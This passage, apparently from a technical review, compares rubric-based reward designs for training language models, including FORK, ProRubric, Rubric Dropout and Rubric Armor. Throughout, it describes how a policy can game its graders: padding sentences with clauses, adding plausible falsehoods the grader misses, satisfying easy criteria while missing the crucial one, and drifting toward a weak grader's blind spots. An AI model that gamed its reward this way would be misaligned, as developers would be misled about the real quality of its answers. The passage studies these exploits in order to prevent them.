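Standard training failed unusually badly here. An answer of 9,195 characters is about as long as 2,000 tokens allow, so many answers probably reached that limit. In one printed example, the policy answers a question about coughing, ends with "Stay well!", and then starts the answer again, several times. The answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy grew to only 5,800 characters and still won about a fifth of their comparisons. FORK's lead over coverage training would probably be smaller against a run like that.

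The win rates also depend on the judge's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues and explicitly favor conciseness. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%, and the win rate of a simpler variant, in which the grader directly judges whether each sentence is necessary, rose from 44.0% to 84.6%. So the evidence that a precision term helps is much stronger than the evidence that sharing credit is the best way to compute it.

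FORK also did not make the model more accurate than it was before training. On a scale of 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 before training, 3.77 after standard training and 4.81 after FORK. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73, while conciseness fell from 5.58 to 4.49. FORK evidently prevented most of the loss in factual correctness from coverage training and kept the gain in completeness.

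In science, FORK won 61.5% of comparisons with the untrained model and standard training won 38.6%. FORK's disadvantage was larger on ResearchQA, a separate benchmark of scholarly questions, where its recall was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. Readers who want a broad survey of a field may prefer the longer answer.

### A precision score inherits the grader's errors

To choose a grader, Ryu and colleagues compared five models with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did best overall. Its correlation with the majority was 0.719 on whether an answer met a criterion, 0.703 on factual correctness, and only 0.534 on whether a sentence was necessary. No candidate exceeded 0.575 on necessity.

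FORK avoids the hardest judgment by identifying which sentences serve which criteria and then where to set the threshold, a decision on which the same grader reached 0.760. Ryu and colleagues also took 723 sentences from the untrained model's answers and removed those that FORK marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone, but it fell steadily when they instead removed sentences that the grader had directly labelled unnecessary. This shows that FORK is better than direct grading at finding sentences the rubric doesn't require, though the rubric may omit some of what a reader needs.

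FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it serves a criterion in the rubric, so it discourages useful content that the rubric leaves out. If the rubric for the seasons question doesn't mention the Southern Hemisphere, a true sentence explaining that its summer falls in December will lower the reward. Under a coverage reward, the sentence would have no effect. Paraphrase creates a similar problem when the grader fails to recognize a key point in unfamiliar words. The answer then loses recall because the point seems to be missing, and precision because the sentence seems unnecessary. A semantic precision term is far more tolerant of paraphrase than a lexical one, but the answer is still penalized twice whenever the grader makes this mistake.

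A policy can exploit the errors in the other direction. The correctness check relies on the grader's stored knowledge, so a plausible falsehood that the grader fails to detect counts as correct. FORK also counts sentences, not clauses, so a policy could add several unneeded clauses to a sentence that makes one needed point. Ryu and colleagues don't report either form of gaming. GPT-5.4, which had no part in training, preferred FORK's answers, so the policy can't have been merely exploiting its training grader.

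### Checking claims against a source

A developer can also penalize unsupported claims but not other unlisted content. This is easiest when a source document contains everything the answer may say. Ryu and colleagues describe such a reward by Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) for models that write clinical notes from a dialogue. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the dialogue implies, recall is the share of the dialogue's claims that the note includes, and the reward is *F*₁. If a dialogue contains ten claims and a note makes eight, of which seven are supported and distinct, precision is 7/8, recall is 7/10 and the reward is 0.78. A paraphrased claim counts toward both precision and recall if the checker recognizes that the dialogue implies it.

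Support alone is a poor reward, because the safest way to avoid unsupported claims is to make fewer claims. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with support and key-point coverage as rewards, separately and together. Their support score *G* is 1 if the grader finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer passes 60% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer 21% of the time. In early runs with support as the only reward, one model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

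Their coverage score *C* has two levels. Required key points earn up to 0.8, and optional ones earn the remaining 0.2 only after the answer has covered all the required ones. The full combination is

$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

where *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote earlier. The terms are added, so a single unsupported sentence costs half a point but doesn't cancel the credit for coverage.

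The training set had 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns of figures are averages over four tests of factual answers. CL-bench is a separate benchmark scored with checklists, and the last column is the share of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Writing wins |
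|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Each reward alone improved the quality it measured but worsened the other. Coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims and cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half. Combining the two rewards modestly improved every measure over the untrained model. With an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the combination raised every measure except the number of claims, which fell from 19.4 to 17.8. The share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2%, and coverage rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. The results for the individual tests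 don't quite reproduce those averages, but they point in the same direction.

A reward can teach a model to use a document more fully, but it can't supply facts that the model never learned. Training the Qwen model with the full combination raised coverage from 48% to 65% on three of the four tests. The fourth test asks about people and provides no document, and there the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% to zero.

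The all-or-nothing rule also makes paraphrase riskier. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of supported sentences, perhaps because their wording differs from the document's, an answer with 25 supported sentences has a 40% chance of losing its entire support score. A score based on the share of supported sentences would lose only 2% on average.

### Penalties for lists that are too long or too short

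Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use the share of unsupported items and add a rule about length. Their policy doesn't answer questions. It reads the internal activations of a language model that is responding to a prompt and lists the instructions the prompt contained. An LLM grader compares that list with the true instructions, and the reward is

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \cdot \text{hallucination} - P_{\text{len}}$$

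Hallucination is the share of listed items that are unsupported. There is no length penalty if the list has between half and one and a half times as many items as the reference. Each item above or below that range lowers the reward by 0.15. If the reference has six instructions, a list of nine has no length penalty, a list of twelve has a penalty of 0.45, and a list of two has a penalty of 0.15. The lower limit is meant to stop a policy from avoiding the hallucination penalty by merging several instructions into one vague item.

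Unlike R3's word penalty, this one doesn't apply to items omitted from the reference, such as "be polite", if the prompt or response clearly supports them, so they aren't counted as hallucinations. The grader also matches items by meaning, so rewording an instruction shouldn't lower the score.

Gressel and colleagues trained the policy by imitation and then with GRPO. On four kinds of prompt absent from the training data, GRPO raised coverage from 69.1% to 76.7% and lowered hallucination from 3.7% to 2.0%. On prompts with hidden malicious instructions, coverage rose from 53.1% to 68.5% and hallucination fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. Four runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical averages. This is a good example of coverage rising without more hallucination, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length rule from that of the hallucination penalty.

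The length rule can heavily penalize good answers when the reference is short. GPT-5.5, tested as a comparison, tried to infer the instructions from the response alone. On simple prompts it covered 91.9% of the instructions with no hallucinations, but its average reward was only 0.396, so the length rule must have removed about 0.52. If a prompt has one instruction, a list of five items loses 0.525 even if every item is well supported. A developer would need to allow a wider range of list lengths for explanations, because people can reasonably divide the same content into two points or five.

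### Criteria that count only together

A model can also game a coverage reward by meeting easy criteria and missing the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in training medical models to adding up scores for separate criteria. A reminder to drink water is much easier to write than the correct decision to call an ambulance, but it can add as much to the score.

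The paper's remedy is to group criteria and award a group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the seasons question, a developer might group the tilt with the steeper light and longer days, and leave the denial about distance on its own. A perfect grader that scores the key points separately gives 1/3 to the false answer that mentions the tilt but says it doesn't matter. With grouping, that answer gets 0, and the correct paraphrase still gets 1.0.

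The proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups, rewrite each group as a short description, and add a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen3-4B. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Medical reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
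|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. But a single overall rating of the same list and a version that gave partial credit within groups each did as well as ProRubric. The improvement therefore seems to come from no longer giving isolated items separate points, and strict all-or-nothing groups are only one way to do this. In science, where criteria often describe steps of a derivation, grouping without rewriting recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

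Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped. A length limit cuts whatever comes last, which may be the part the patient needs. This result suggests that FORK's advantage comes from choosing what to leave out and not just from brevity, although the two papers used different models and judges.

The paper tested the rewards on edited answers to 300 medical prompts before any training. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points under separate criteria and by 2.2 under ProRubric, but lowered it by 0.3 under plain grouping. Paraphrasing an answer changed all three rewards by only about one point. This is direct evidence that an LLM grader's scores can be robust to rewording, at least on average and for answers from an untrained model. Gains on some answers could still have offset losses on others.

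In principle, grouping increases the penalty for each failure to recognize a paraphrase. If a grader has an independent 90% chance of recognizing each reworded criterion, it has only a 59% chance of accepting a correct group of five. Grouping keywords would be much worse, because one synonym could remove the credit for every match in the group.

A lenient grader creates the opposite problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders often accepted compound criteria that an answer only partly met, and ProRubric's grader could make the same mistake because it gives one verdict per group of items. A developer could instead have the grader judge each item separately and have a program check that every item passed, which should prevent credit for an incomplete group.

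Grouping doesn't remove the incentive to write more, because the reward still adds the groups' scores together. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, and still scored well below the untrained model's on appropriateness. Adding one criterion that required a direct answer suited to the user raised ProRubric's score from 36.8 to 43.2 and the score for separate criteria from 26.0 to 34.2. Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria, on necessity and correctness, helped far less. Weight may explain some of the difference, since the direct-answer criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total.

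### Changing the criteria during training

A policy has plenty of time to find a shortcut when every training step rewards the same criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random selection of criteria at each step. If *m_k* is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The method uses the same selected criteria for all rollouts for a prompt, because GRPO compares those rollouts with one another. It needs no extra grader calls. It keeps at least three criteria, so it would keep all three key points about the seasons.

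Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping criteria at random shrinks every rollout's expected lead over its group by the same proportion, but it adds more noise to leads that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two rollouts each lead their group by 0.4, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an expected lead of 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first rollout and 0.1 for the second. Noisy rewards are harder to learn from, so the policy should learn single-criterion tricks more slowly. The same noise affects a rollout that leads because it alone made the crucial point. Yang and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

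They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to prompts from separate benchmarks. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to satisfy the weaker grader. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with later scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Best score, stronger grader | Later score, stronger grader | Later gap between graders |
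|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced the decline, especially in science, and had little effect on the best score. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a model scoring 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. Occasional checks with a stronger grader are therefore more useful than dropout if the developer can afford them, and dropout is an inexpensive safeguard if not. Each condition had only one run, and the benefit was smaller or absent in some runs with smaller models. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

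Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropping, because a trick can still earn reward from one copy when the other is dropped. If two equivalent criteria are each dropped independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further raised the stronger grader's scores at every model size.

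Leaving criteria out at random doesn't help with paraphrase. The grader still judges the remaining criteria the same way, and an answer that matches no keywords on the full list also matches none on a subset.

### Testing the list before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the criteria before training starts, whereas the previous repairs take the criteria as given or rearrange them. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a separate judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another model revises the rubric until the answer fails. A reviewer then checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times per prompt.

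One of their examples asks for the capital of France. A rubric that checks only the name passes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, while the repaired rubric catches the error. The three key points about the seasons have a similar gap. An answer could meet all three by describing the tilt and the summer light correctly and denying that distance matters, yet still claim that seasons occur because the Sun burns hotter in summer. A new criterion requiring the answer to identify the tilt as the cause would reject this answer but still accept "leans to one side", because it requires a causal relation rather than particular wording.

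On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Accuracy was 72.8% when the researchers kept the cycle of writing answers and revising but stopped trying to fool the rubric, so the deliberate search for loopholes accounts for much of the gain. They also used the rubrics to train three models and report the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

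The search looks only for bad answers that pass, so the reviewer is the only safeguard against criteria becoming too strict. A developer could also have a model write correct answers in unusual words, then revise any criterion that rejects them. This would test robustness to paraphrase before training, when mistakes in the list are still easy to fix.
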